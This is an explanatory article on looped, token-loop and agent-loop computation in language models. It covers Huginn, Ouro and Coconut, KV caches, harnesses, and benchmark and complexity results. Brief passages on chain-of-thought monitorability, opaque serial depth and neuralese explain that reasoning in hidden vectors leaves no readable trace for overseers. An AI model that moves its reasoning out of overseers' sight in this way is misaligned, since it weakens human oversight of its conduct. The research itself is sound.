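# Looped and recursive computation in language models, and whether training for it produces agents

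## Three kinds of loop, and what would count as a native agent

A large language model is a neural network that predicts which fragment of text is likely to come next. Software adds one likely fragment to the text and runs the network again. Looped or recursive computation repeats some part of this process, using the result of each round as the input to the next. The loop can run inside the network before any new text appears, over text the network has already produced, or over actions, such as running a program or opening a web page, whose results come back as text. An agent is usually defined as a system that pursues a goal through many such actions. Researchers disagree about which of these loops explains how agents behave, and about whether training a model to iterate is enough to make it an agent.

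### How a network produces one token

The fragments are tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (Pakniyat, 2026) uses GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model, as a reference case because it is small. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. The network first turns each token into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers, and adds information about its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in this model, each of which adds a correction to the output of the layer below. One run through the whole stack is a forward pass. At the top, the network converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software draws one token according to those probabilities.

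Within a layer, attention moves information between positions. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from each position's vector. It scores the query at one position against the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. A mask sets the weights of later positions to zero, so no information flows from right to left. A small network then transforms each position's vector separately.

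Because of the mask, adding a token to the end of a text changes none of the vectors for earlier tokens, so the software can store their keys and values in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. According to *Beyond Speedup* (2026), the attention work for each new token grows in proportion to the length of the text with the cache, rather than with the square of the length. But the cache takes up memory. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) puts it at 69,120 bytes per token for DeepSeek-V2, or about 7 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens, even though the model's design compresses the cache.

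### Why the network has to write things down

A layer processes all positions in parallel, so steps that depend on one another have to happen in different layers. *Turbo Connection* (2026) cites the example of two-hop questions, such as where a book's author was born, for which language models resolve the first hop in the lower layers and the second in the higher ones. An intermediate result that emerges only near the top comes too late for another lookup in the same pass. Widening the network lets it do more work in parallel but doesn't lengthen the chain of dependent steps it can carry out.

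Nearly all current models use the architecture just described, the transformer. A transformer of constant depth falls within TC⁰, a class of circuits whose depth stays the same however long the input becomes. *Let Me Think!* (2025) applies this result to graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a chain of links joins two points. If a common but unproved conjecture is true, TC⁰ circuits cannot solve this problem in general. That limit concerns inputs of unlimited length. For graphs of limited size, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a suitable transformer with 32 layers can decide connectivity for any graph of up to 128 points, and that 80 layers raise the figure to about 2.1 billion. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*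 (2025) cites experiments in which transformers had more trouble learning the task as the graphs grew.

Writing gets round the limit. A token that the network has just produced enters the next forward pass at the bottom layer, with the whole stack again available for work on it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that in a transformer this is the only route from a later layer back to an earlier one, so any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps must at some point pass through the text. The text that a model writes as working before its answer is its chain of thought. (The longest chain that a system can complete without passing through anything readable is its opaque serial depth, a term from Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*.)

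### Three update rules

A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, applies the same block of layers several times within one forward pass. If *h* stands for the vectors at all positions and *B* for the block, the rule is

*h* ← *B*(*h*), carried out *R* times,

where *R* is the loop count. Other layers may run once before the block and once after it. Raschka, who writes on model architectures, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which sends its vectors through a stack of 22 layers twice. The model then has the depth of 44 layers and the storage needs of 22, at nearly double the computation. According to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, The Information reported in September 2026, on the word of an anonymous source, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also uses recurrent depth. OpenAI has not described the architecture. Its chief scientist, Jakub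 Pachocki, did not deny the report, and put the depth of Astra's computation "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

Ordinary generation is the token loop. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write it as

*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ⊕ *M*(*S*ₖ),

where *S*ₖ is the text after *k* steps, *M* is a forward pass together with the draw of a token, and ⊕ means appending.

For the agent loop, Pakniyat describes a system that switches between two modes. The token loop runs until the model emits a marker for a tool call. Generation then halts, something outside the network executes the call, and the result joins the text. In simplified notation,

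*S*′ = *S* ⊕ *a* ⊕ *o*, with (*o*, *w*′) = Env(*w*, *a*),

where *a* is the action that the model has written out, *o* is the observation that comes back, and *w* is the state of the world outside, which the action may change. The loops nest: one turn of the agent loop usually contains many turns of the token loop, and in a looped model each of those contains *R* runs of the block.

| Loop | Carried from step to step | What grows | What stays fixed |
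|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated layers | The vectors at each position | The depth of the computation and its cost | The text, the weights, the size of each vector |
| Token loop | The text so far, with its KV cache | Both, by one token a step | The weights, and the number of layers in each forward pass |
| Agent loop | The text, and whatever the actions changed outside | The record of actions and results | The weights |

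The text's length is limited by the model's context window, the number of tokens it can attend to at once, which is 1,024 in GPT-2-small. When the window is full, Pakniyat's equations drop the oldest tokens, while agent software more often replaces old material with a summary.

Only the agent loop brings in new information. Repeating layers and generating more text rework what the prompt and the weights already contain, with some randomness from token sampling.

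### What a token leaves behind

In a common, simplified account of the token loop, the network computes a great deal at each step, emits one token and loses the rest. An analogy from Levy and colleagues can leave this impression. They imagine someone in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word to the board before each reset.

The KV cache, however, persists. GPT-2-small stores a key and a value of 768 numbers each for every token in each of its twelve layers, a total of 18,432 numbers per token, and attention uses them when processing later tokens. By comparison, the choice of one token among 50,257 conveys less than 16 bits. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) treats the cache as the state of the token loop. Each step takes the old cache and the newest token, and returns a longer cache and a prediction.

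This formulation and the one by Levy and colleagues describe the same process. Pakniyat proves that a step from the cache gives exactly the same prediction as a fresh run over the whole text, and Levy and colleagues note that the cache holds nothing the network could not recompute from the tokens. The text therefore determines everything that follows, apart from the randomness in sampling. The person at the whiteboard has to reread the whole board and repeat the same thoughts, while the model reuses stored results. The one-word account is wrong about how much finished work is available to the next step.

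A layer computes its keys and values from the output of the layer below, so a later token can use a result only at a higher layer than the one that produced it. The top layer's output affects later tokens only through the choice of token. A chain of computation that runs through the cache alone therefore can't pass through more layers than the model has, however many tokens the model processes. A longer chain has to go through a written token.

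The cache carries more information forward than the chosen word alone, but it is less settled how far trained models use it to prepare for later tokens. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) found little computation devoted to later tokens in GPT-2 and a noticeable amount in larger models. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) showed that, in path-finding tasks, the computation before the first output already held a good deal of information about later positions. By contrast, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) found that in Google's Gemma 2, the features that training had shaped for later tokens contributed less to predicting those tokens than the features that served the immediate next token. This suggests that much apparent foresight is a by-product of needing similar information to predict neighbouring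 tokens.

### A path of five links

An example problem is to decide whether a path joins point A to point F, given the links A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E and E–F in scrambled order.

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for a looped model keeps a yes-or-no entry for every pair of points, starting with a yes for each pair joined directly by a link. In each round, a pair gets a yes if some midpoint has a yes with both of its members, so the maximum path length covered doubles. In a chain of five links from A to F, the first round finds A–C and C–E, the second combines them into A–E, and the third adds E–F to get A–F. Two rounds would not be enough, because they cover at most four links, while three cover up to eight. Each round uses a block of two layers, so with 17 preparatory layers and one final layer, the whole computation for six points takes 24 layers. It also needs 216 blank tokens in the input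 as working space. An ordinary 24-layer network could contain the same computation unrolled. A cruder block that extended the path by one link per run would have to run five times. Either way, the steps happen in the model's vectors, and the model produces no readable output before the answer.

In the token loop, the model writes that A leads to B, that B leads to C, and so on to F. Each written letter is the starting point for the next lookup, which takes only a shallow computation. All five steps appear in the text, where a reader can follow them. Doubling has no equally efficient counterpart here. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC⁰ if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length. So unless the usual conjecture fails, a chain of thought on large graphs must have more steps than the looped model has loops.

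Now suppose that the prompt names only A and F, and that each point is a web page with a link to the next. Neither repeated layers nor a longer chain of thought can answer the question, because the links are not in the input. The model requests page A and gets a link to B, then requests B, and continues until the fifth request returns a link to F. These five steps happen outside the network, and each can go wrong. A page may fail to load, or page D may have a second link that leads nowhere. The model could also write a short program that follows the links, and run it once. The agent loop would then run once while an ordinary processor took the five steps, so a count of iterations means little without knowing what each iteration does.

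### Model and harness

When page D has a dead end, something has to notice, go back, remember which link failed, and stop once F appears. This behaviour may come from the trained weights or from the software around the model, which is called the harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026) adopts the formula "Agent = Model + Harness", which it says an engineer named Trivedy popularised in a series for the software company LangChain in early 2026. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, takes an example from Anthropic's documentation, in which Claude Code, the company's coding product, is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

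Macedo defines a harness by four conditions, each necessary and together sufficient. It maintains a loop of reasoning, action and observation; gives the model tools; manages what enters and leaves the context; and has at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions, such as a limit on steps or a check that a claimed result exists. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) treats all of this as the single job of giving the model the context it needs at every step, and nothing misleading.

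An agent's behaviour is poor evidence about its model because the behaviour also depends on the harness. A harness update can change the available tools, how context is handled or when the loop ends, and so change behaviour while the weights stay the same. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) therefore held the model constant across 35 harness releases to isolate the harness's contribution.

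*Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) expresses the distinction in two formulas. Let π_θ be the policy of a model with weights θ, meaning the probabilities it assigns to possible actions in a given situation. In a pipeline-based agent, the action is *a* = *f*(π_θ), where *f* is hand-written logic outside the model. In a model-native agent, π_agent ≡ π_θ, meaning the agent's policy is the model's policy. Taken strictly, this identity describes a limiting case, since a model still needs external software to carry out actions such as opening a file.

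### A working definition of native agency

Native agentic behaviour is therefore best defined relative to a minimal harness, which executes the model's calls, returns the results and does little else. The working definition has five parts, each of which an observer can check from a record of the run.

A model holds a goal if its actions still serve the original task after, say, fifty steps, without anything restating the task. A harness can produce the same effect by repeating the task in every prompt. A model chooses tools if it selects and orders its calls based on earlier results, whereas a fixed pipeline would run a search and then a summary regardless of what the search returned.

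Recovering from errors means changing the next action to fit the failure when a call fails or a conclusion proves wrong. A harness can supply a cruder version by retrying automatically. Error recovery is important in long tasks, as a bound in Pakniyat's paper shows. If each claim has at least a probability α of being wrong, given that all earlier ones were right, the chance of *M* correct claims in a row is at most (1 − α)^*M*. If α is 0.01, a run of a hundred claims is free of errors at most 37 per cent of the time. The bound doesn't apply to the final result, since a later step can repair an earlier error.

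A model manages its own memory when its actions determine what it writes down, looks up again or discards. Otherwise, a harness summarises the history whenever the context window fills. Stopping means ending when the task is complete, or reporting that it can't be completed, without being forced to by a step limit or an external test.

The boundaries of this definition are partly a matter of choice. Sang and colleagues count three core capabilities: planning, tool use and memory. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists error recovery and stopping among the things a harness determines, which is a good reason to ask whether a model can do them unaided. All five come in degrees. The definition's minimal harness fails two of Macedo's four conditions, context management and independent control, so by his test it is not a harness. That would be a serious defect in deployment, but it is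 right for finding out what the weights contribute, because a control that works regardless of what the model does cannot be evidence of what the model has learned.

There are three main views of where agentic behaviour comes from. The first is that it comes from the network itself, because a model that can repeat its layers can work through a plan before it writes or acts. The second is that it comes from training, because a model rewarded for iterating over its own text, or for calling itself on parts of a problem, learns to behave as an agent. The third is that it comes from the software and surroundings. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) says that agency "emerges from the coupling of the model with the environment".

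## The view that the loop belongs inside the network

A chain of thought gives a transformer more steps by making it write. Researchers who prefer repeated layers regard this as an indirect way to add computation. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, argue that many reasoning problems need a deep computation but not many parameters (weights). Adding up a long list of figures, for example, means repeating the same operation. An ordinary transformer stores a separate layer for each further step, whereas a looped model can reuse one block. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes looping as a way to separate the depth of the computation from the number of parameters.

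The same researchers object to making models reason in text. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, call it wasteful to reduce extensive internal computation to one word at a time. They suggest that a vector could hold several possibilities at once and capture thinking that is hard to put into words, such as spatial or physical intuition. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, point out that most words in a chain of thought only keep it fluent, while a few require difficult planning, yet a standard model spends nearly the same computation on each. They also cite brain-imaging studies in which the language network stayed largely inactive during reasoning, though this is an analogy, not evidence about transformers.

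Looping also has practical advantages. Geiping and colleagues say it needs no training data with worked solutions. According to the comparison of methods in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), repeated layers take up no room in the context, while a written chain of thought takes up more as the reasoning grows. The number of loops can also vary with difficulty, so that an easy token exits after one or two loops and a hard one after many. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) names this as a central motivation for recent work. But it also points out that each loop lengthens the wait by another pass through the block, and that a standard KV cache stores separate keys and values for every loop.

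These arguments support looping as a way to improve reasoning, and its proponents claim no more than that. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, claim better use of stored knowledge, and safer and more consistent answers. Geiping and colleagues come closest to a larger claim, hoping that latent reasoning will capture motor planning. Hao and colleagues use "planning" to mean searching for a route through statements already in the prompt. None of the four groups claims that looping turns a model into an agent, and none of their main experiments has a model call a tool and respond to the result.
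Extending their findings to agency requires the further premise that the main thing agents lack is computation before each action. That is plausible for choosing a tool or working out why a call failed, since both depend on inferences from earlier results, but less plausible for keeping notes or giving up on an impossible task, which a model could get wrong however long it computed.

### Early looped transformers

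The idea is nearly as old as the transformer. In *Universal Transformers*, Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) reused the same weights at every layer while processing all positions in parallel. They reported better results than standard transformers on several algorithmic and language tasks, including a gain of 0.9 points on a common score for English–German translation. ALBERT, a 2019 language model, repeated its layers a fixed number of times to save parameters. In 2021 and 2022, work on "deep thinking" networks for algorithmic puzzles introduced two techniques later used in language models: training with a random number of iterations, and supplying the input again at every step. In 2023, Giannou and colleagues showed that a looped transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard idealisation of a general-purpose computer. Language model developers mostly ignored this work. Saunshi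 and colleagues give the main reason, which is that a model whose layers all differ predicts text better than a looped one that uses the same amount of computation. Interest returned when researchers began to measure reasoning separately from text prediction.

### Huginn: a core that can run any number of times

Huginn, which Geiping and colleagues trained in December 2024, was by their account the first looped language model of its scale. It has 3.5 billion parameters in eight layers, divided into three groups. Two opening layers, the prelude *P*, turn the input tokens *x* into vectors *e*. Four layers form the core block *B*, which the model runs *R* times. Two closing layers, the coda *C*, turn the result into probabilities *p* for the next token. If *s* stands for the vectors that the core revises, one forward pass is

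*e* = *P*(*x*)

*s*₀ ~ *N*(0, σ²*I*)

*s*ᵢ = *B*(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁), for *i* = 1, …, *R*

*p* = *C*(*s*_R).

The second line means that the starting state is drawn at random from a normal distribution. In each loop, the core joins the current state's vector and *e*'s vector end to end at each position, uses a learned matrix to shrink the result to the usual width of 5,280 numbers, and sends it through the four layers.

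Geiping and colleagues explain why they supply *e* repeatedly by comparing the process to gradient descent, a method for finding the lowest point of a curve by taking small steps downhill. Each step requires the data that define the curve. They think the process would be unstable if the core received the input only once, as its starting state. They start the core from a random state to make it reach the same result from any starting point. When they restarted the finished model from several random states, the vectors followed similar paths.

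The model executes 2 + 4*R* + 2 layers, where *R* is the number of loops. That makes 20 layers at 4 loops, 132 at 32 and 260 at 64, always from the same eight stored layers. The core has about 1.5 billion parameters, so running it 32 times, along with the rest of the model, takes about as much computation as one pass through an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters.

To make the loop count adjustable, the team varied it during training. For each small batch of text, the software drew a rate from a skewed (log-normal) distribution with a mean of 32, then drew a count from a Poisson distribution with that rate and added one. Most counts fell below the average and a few far above it. The training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next tokens, therefore averages over loop counts as well as over texts:

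*L*(θ) = E_x E_R [ loss(*m*_θ(*x*, *R*), *x*′) ],

where *m*_θ(*x*, *R*) is the prediction after *R* loops and *x*′ is the same text moved along by one token. A model with a low loss of this kind has to predict well at many depths, and its user can choose the depth afterwards.

Training a model with long loops takes a lot of memory. Backpropagation, which calculates how each weight should change, works backwards from the loss through the steps that led to it and needs their intermediate results in memory. Huginn's training backpropagated through at most the last eight loops, so running more than eight did not require more memory. The prelude still received a training signal because its output entered each of those loops.

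Two attempts failed before the final run. In the first, each loop mixed the positions a little more, until the vectors for all tokens were nearly identical. In the second, the core learned to ignore the state it received, and the model predicted text as well with one loop as with 32. Building a loop into a model therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to use it. Rearranging the normalising steps within each layer and lowering the learning rate solved the problem, and the model went on to train on 795 billion tokens, a large share of them code and mathematics.

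The table gives the finished model's percentage scores on four multiple-choice tests. SciQ mostly tests recall of scientific facts, ARC has an easier and a harder set of school science questions, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. Guessing would score 25% on each.

| Loops | Layers executed | SciQ | ARC, easy | ARC, challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
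| 1 | 8 | 47.1 | 34.9 | 24.1 | 29.3 |
| 4 | 20 | 84.8 | 57.2 | 23.0 | 36.1 |
| 8 | 36 | 91.5 | 66.1 | 32.5 | 45.1 |
| 16 | 68 | 93.6 | 68.4 | 34.4 | 48.7 |
| 32 | 132 | 93.5 | 69.9 | 38.2 | 65.2 |

The team also tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. With one loop, Huginn solved none of them. With 32, it solved 34.8 per cent under strict marking of the answer's format and 42.1 per cent under lenient marking. The prompt included eight worked examples and the model wrote out its working, so these scores depend on the token loop as well as the repeated layers.

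Geiping and colleagues conclude that harder tasks need more loops. SciQ fits this, since its score stops rising after 16 loops. HellaSwag fits less well. Geiping and colleagues describe its score as close to its peak after eight loops, but their table shows it 20 points higher after 32 loops than after eight. The number of loops needed also depended on how many examples the prompt contained. On the harder ARC questions, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops with no examples, and only after about 32 with 25 to 50 examples.

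As a control, the team trained the same eight layers with a single pass through the core. After 180 billion tokens each, Huginn with 32 loops solved 9.0 per cent of the GSM8K problems and the control solved 1.8 per cent. The control used only a fraction of the computation, so the result shows that looping improves an eight-layer model, but not that it works better than other uses of the same computation. Huginn's scores with a single loop hardly rose between 180 and 795 billion tokens, so nearly everything it learned in that time depended on running the core repeatedly. Huginn did better than the older Pythia models and about as well as the first OLMo model with 7 billion parameters. It did far worse than OLMo 2, which was trained on five times as much text and solved 61.9 per cent of the GSM8K problems.

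Huginn has no trained mechanism for deciding when to stop. Geiping and colleagues tried stopping it when two successive loops gave almost the same probabilities for the next token. This lowered the score on a conversation test only from 5.63 to 5.56. Moral scenarios took 3.5 more loops on average than high-school mathematics. The loop count depended on how quickly the predictions settled, which may not match what people find difficult.

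### Ouro: four loops and a trained exit

Zhu and colleagues, a group led from the Chinese company ByteDance and several universities, trained a simpler loop for about ten times as long. Their Ouro models repeat the whole stack of layers, with no separate prelude or coda. The model with 1.4 billion parameters has 24 layers and the one with 2.6 billion has 48, so four loops execute 96 and 192 layers respectively. Training began with eight loops, but the loss kept jumping, so the team cut the number to four. Midway through training, they made the larger model by duplicating the smaller one's layers. They trained the models on 7.7 trillion tokens in all, with more mathematics and code in the later stages, including questions with written-out solutions.

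An Ouro model can make a prediction after every loop, and a small added component, the exit gate, determines which prediction counts. After loop *t* the gate reads the vector at the current position and returns a number λₜ between 0 and 1, the probability of stopping now for a token that has got this far. The probability of stopping at exactly loop *t* is then

*p*(*t*) = λₜ (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₜ₋₁),

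and the last loop receives whatever probability is left. Suppose the gate returns 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 after the first three loops. The probabilities of stopping at loops one to four are 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. In use there is no drawing of lots. The software adds up the probabilities loop by loop and stops when the sum reaches a threshold that the user has set. At a threshold of 0.5 this token would stop after the second loop, and at 0.9 it would go through all four.

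The gate and the language model first train together. For each token the loss is

*L* = Σₜ *p*(*t*) ℓ(*t*) − β *H*(*p*),

where ℓ(*t*) is the prediction error after loop *t*, *H*(*p*) is the entropy of the stopping probabilities, which is highest when all four are equal, and β is a small constant (0.1 at first, later 0.05). Without the entropy term, training would reinforce its own early preferences. Later loops tend to predict better, so the gate shifts probability towards them. They then have more influence on the loss, improve further and attract still more probability, until every token uses the maximum. The entropy term penalises this collapse.

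In a second stage, Zhu and colleagues froze the language model and trained only the gate, on evidence of whether each loop had been worthwhile. If *I* is the amount by which the latest loop reduced the prediction error, with zero as its minimum, the target probability for continuing is

*w* = sigmoid(50 (*I* − 0.005)),

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A reduction of 0.1 gives a target of 0.99. A loop that achieved nothing gives 0.44, so even then the gate learns only to lean towards stopping. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, the smaller model scored about 66 per cent at an average of 2.5 loops with this gate, against 67.4 per cent with all four. The gate from the first stage alone reached about 64 per cent. A rule without any training, which stops when the vectors have nearly ceased to change, came within one or two points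 of the best gate. It resembles the rule for Huginn, and its success suggests that most of the saving comes from the way the loop settles and little from what the gate has learned.

Most of the benefit came from the early loops. The smaller model's MMLU score rose from 41.2 after one loop to 60.4 after two, 66.7 after three and 67.5 after four, then slipped when the team ran more loops than in training. Zhu and colleagues compared the models with larger ordinary transformers from several families, of which Alibaba's Qwen3 was among the strongest. In the table, BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, MATH500 contains competition problems, and HumanEval tests the writing of short programs.

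| Test | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| BBH | 71.0 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
| GSM8K | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| MATH500 | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |
| HumanEval | 74.4 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 84.8 |

Zhu and colleagues summarise such figures as a two- to threefold gain in efficiency per parameter. Across all twelve of their tests, the smaller Ouro beat Qwen3 4B on four and the larger beat Qwen3 8B on six, mostly in reasoning and mathematics. That is a strong result for models with about a third of the parameters and roughly a fifth of the training text. But looping four times reduces storage but not computation, and the two families differ in data as well as design. The data may account for part of the wide gap on MATH500, since Ouro's last training stage included solved problems. After further training to write long chains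 of thought, the larger Ouro scored 64.7 per cent on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 73.0 per cent for Qwen3 8B.

### Stored knowledge and its use

To find out where the gain comes from, Zhu and colleagues ran controlled tests on much smaller models. They invented biographies for 20,000 to 500,000 people, each with a name and five attributes such as a birth date and an employer, and trained models of 1 to 40 million parameters to memorise them. Because they had picked the attributes at random, they could calculate how many bits of information a model had stored. The models stored about two bits per parameter whether they ran their layers once or four times, so looping did not increase their capacity for facts.

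A second test required almost no factual knowledge. The models had to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions modulo 23, where numbers start again from 0 after 22, without writing out any steps. For expressions with up to 24 operations, a model with three layers was right 11.0 per cent of the time when it ran them once and 92.2 per cent when it ran them four times. Twelve distinct layers, which use the same amount of computation as three layers run four times, reached 34.8 per cent. But for expressions with up to 16 operations, twelve distinct layers did better than six layers run twice, scoring 94.4 per cent against 88.5 per cent.

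The third test used three-hop questions about invented people, which require one more step than "Who is the teacher of the instructor of A?" Looped models learned to answer them from fewer examples. In a looped model, a first answer found near the top of the stack goes back to the bottom, where the layers that hold the next fact can use it. Zhu and colleagues also conjecture that an ordinary model has to learn the same lookup separately at several depths, while a looped model has to learn it only once. They conclude that looping helps a model manipulate knowledge but not store it. The experiments support this conclusion for small models and artificial tasks, but it is still unclear how much of the difference between Ouro and Qwen3 it explains.

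Saunshi and colleagues, mostly at Google, had already found a similar split in language models with up to a billion parameters, each trained on 250 billion tokens. In the table, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. The other columns show the percentage of correct answers. Closed-book questions test memory, and the "reasoning primitives" are small puzzles such as following a chain of assignments (a = 1, c = a, so what is c?).

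| Model | Perplexity | Closed-book questions | Mathematics problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 distinct layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers, run once | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, run twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 layers, run once | 10.12 | 1.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 layers, run six times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| 24 layers, trained to be alike | 7.38 | 12.5 | 36.4 | 57.2 |

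A model that runs four layers six times predicts text much worse than one with 24 distinct layers and stores fewer facts, but it does better on the primitives. With more loops, accuracy rose roughly as the logarithm of depth, so each doubling of depth added about the same amount.

The last row of the table shows an ordinary model with 24 separate layers, which Saunshi and colleagues trained with an added loss term that rewarded similar weights across successive groups of four layers. The model kept its good perplexity and matched or beat the looped models on reasoning, even though its depth is fixed and it cannot run longer on a hard question. At least part of the benefit of looping therefore seems to come from how similar layers affect what a model learns in training, rather than from the ability to keep computing when it answers.

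### What a looped model can simulate

Alongside their experiments, Saunshi and colleagues prove four results about what looped transformers can compute in principle. Like Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem on graphs, these are proofs that suitable weights exist.

Their first result is about combining *n* elements of a finite group. The simplest example is addition modulo a fixed number. A single layer needs only log₂ *n* loops, rounded up, because each loop can merge neighbouring partial results in parallel, so a thousand numbers take ten loops. The layer's width depends little on *n* but grows with the square of the number of elements in the group.

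The second result is more general. A single looped layer can reproduce any ordinary transformer with *L* layers if it runs *L* times, provided that the values inside the original network stay within fixed bounds. If the original has *K* distinct layers, the single layer needs *K* times as many attention heads and about *K* times the internal width, since it has to contain all of them and select the right one in each loop. This saves many parameters when the original repeats a few layers many times, but when all its layers differ, the single layer is about as big as the whole original. So the theorem supports the claim that reasoning needs few parameters, but only for problems whose solution is repetitive.

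One such problem is *p*-hop induction, in which the model starts from the last letter of a string, finds that letter's previous occurrence, moves to the letter just after it, and repeats this *p* times. The third result is that one layer with three attention heads can do this in log₂ *p* + 2 loops (rounded down), which is seven loops for 32 hops. That is close to the minimum depth known for any transformer. In this case training did find a solution. On strings of 256 letters with 32 hops, a single layer looped six times was right 99.5 per cent of the time, compared with 49.0 per cent for one pass and 99.6 per cent for six distinct layers. When adding 32 three-digit numbers, one layer looped twelve times was right 99.6 per cent of the time, while the same layer run once got none right.

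The last theorem shows that looping can simulate chain of thought. If an ordinary transformer reads an input of fixed length, always chooses the most probable token, and writes *m* tokens of working, a looped model with a few more layers per block and slightly wider vectors can produce the same output in *m* loops without writing anything. The looped model receives *m* blank tokens after the input to hold the working. A counter in each position's vector records the current loop number, and a position can't change after its turn has passed. In each loop, attention copies the result from one position to the next, and the small network inside the layer converts it into the vector of the token that the original model would have written.

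This shows that, under those assumptions, repeated layers can do whatever a chain of thought can do. It doesn't show that they do it faster, since *m* written steps become *m* loops, and each loop processes every position, while the token loop with its cache processes only the newest. Saunshi and colleagues see a potential advantage in a looped model's ability to update all its positions in every loop, which could let it develop many latent thoughts in parallel, while a chain of thought adds one token at a time. The group and hop problems, which need only a logarithmic number of loops, are examples where this parallel work helps.

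### Coconut: a vector in place of a word

Hao and colleagues, at the technology company Meta, left the layers alone and changed what passes from one forward pass to the next. Let *h*ₜ be the vector that leaves the top layer at position *t*. In their method, named Coconut for "chain of continuous thought", *h*ₜ itself enters the bottom layer at the next position, in place of the embedding, the vector that represents a chosen token:

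token loop: input at *t* + 1 = embedding of the token chosen from *h*ₜ

Coconut: input at *t* + 1 = *h*ₜ.

A vector fed back in this way is a continuous thought. It carries information from the last layer back to the first without the model choosing a word in between, which an ordinary transformer cannot do. One marker in the text switches the model into this mode and another switches it back. Coconut combines two kinds of loop: like a looped model, it passes on vectors that nobody can read directly, and like the token loop, it runs the whole network for each step and makes the sequence one position longer. The model could learn when to stop, using a small classifier, but a fixed number of thoughts worked about as well, and the team mostly used that.

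Training starts from written solutions and removes them step by step. In the example of the path from A to F, the model would first learn to write all five steps. In the next stage, one or two continuous thoughts replace "A leads to B" and the model writes the other four. Then the second step goes, and so on until only the answer is left. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) writes the loss at stage *k* as

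*L*ₖ = E[ −log *p*_θ(*s*ₖ₊₁, …, *s*_M | *h*ₖ, *x*) ],

where *x* is the question, *s*₁ to *s*_M are the written steps and *h*ₖ is the latent state that stands in for the first *k* of them. Nothing in this formula requires *h*ₖ to encode the missing steps. It only has to make the remaining ones easier to predict, which leaves the model free to find a different representation. The method is slow to train, because each thought depends on the one before it, and *n* thoughts take *n* + 1 forward passes in sequence.

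Hao and colleagues used GPT-2 for their experiments. To test planning, they built ProsQA, in which a prompt states relations between invented categories (for instance, that every grimpus is a rorpus) and the model has to determine which of two categories something belongs to. This requires following up to six links through a network with many paths that don't lead to the answer. To test arithmetic, they used GSM8K. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Pause tokens are identical filler tokens that give the model extra positions to compute in but carry no result forward from the top layer.

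| Training method | ProsQA (planning) | GSM8K (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 77.5 | 42.9 |
| Answer only | 76.7 | 16.5 |
| Coconut | 97.0 | 34.1 |
| Same stages, pause tokens instead of thoughts | 96.6 | 24.1 |
| Same stages, nothing instead of thoughts | 95.5 | 21.6 |
| Coconut without stages | 76.1 | 14.4 |

On the planning task, Coconut beat the written chain of thought by almost 20 points and used 14 tokens instead of 49. Hao and colleagues attribute this to a kind of breadth-first search, which follows several routes at once before settling on one. A model that writes its steps has to commit to a first link, and if that leads nowhere, it tends to invent a connection or end up at the wrong category. They also made Coconut switch back to words after one or two thoughts and recorded the probability of each possible next category. In one problem, the most probable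 category after the first thought had a probability of 0.33. After the second, a category on a different branch had a probability of 0.87. Across the test set, the probabilities were spread over several candidates after the first thought and more concentrated after the second.

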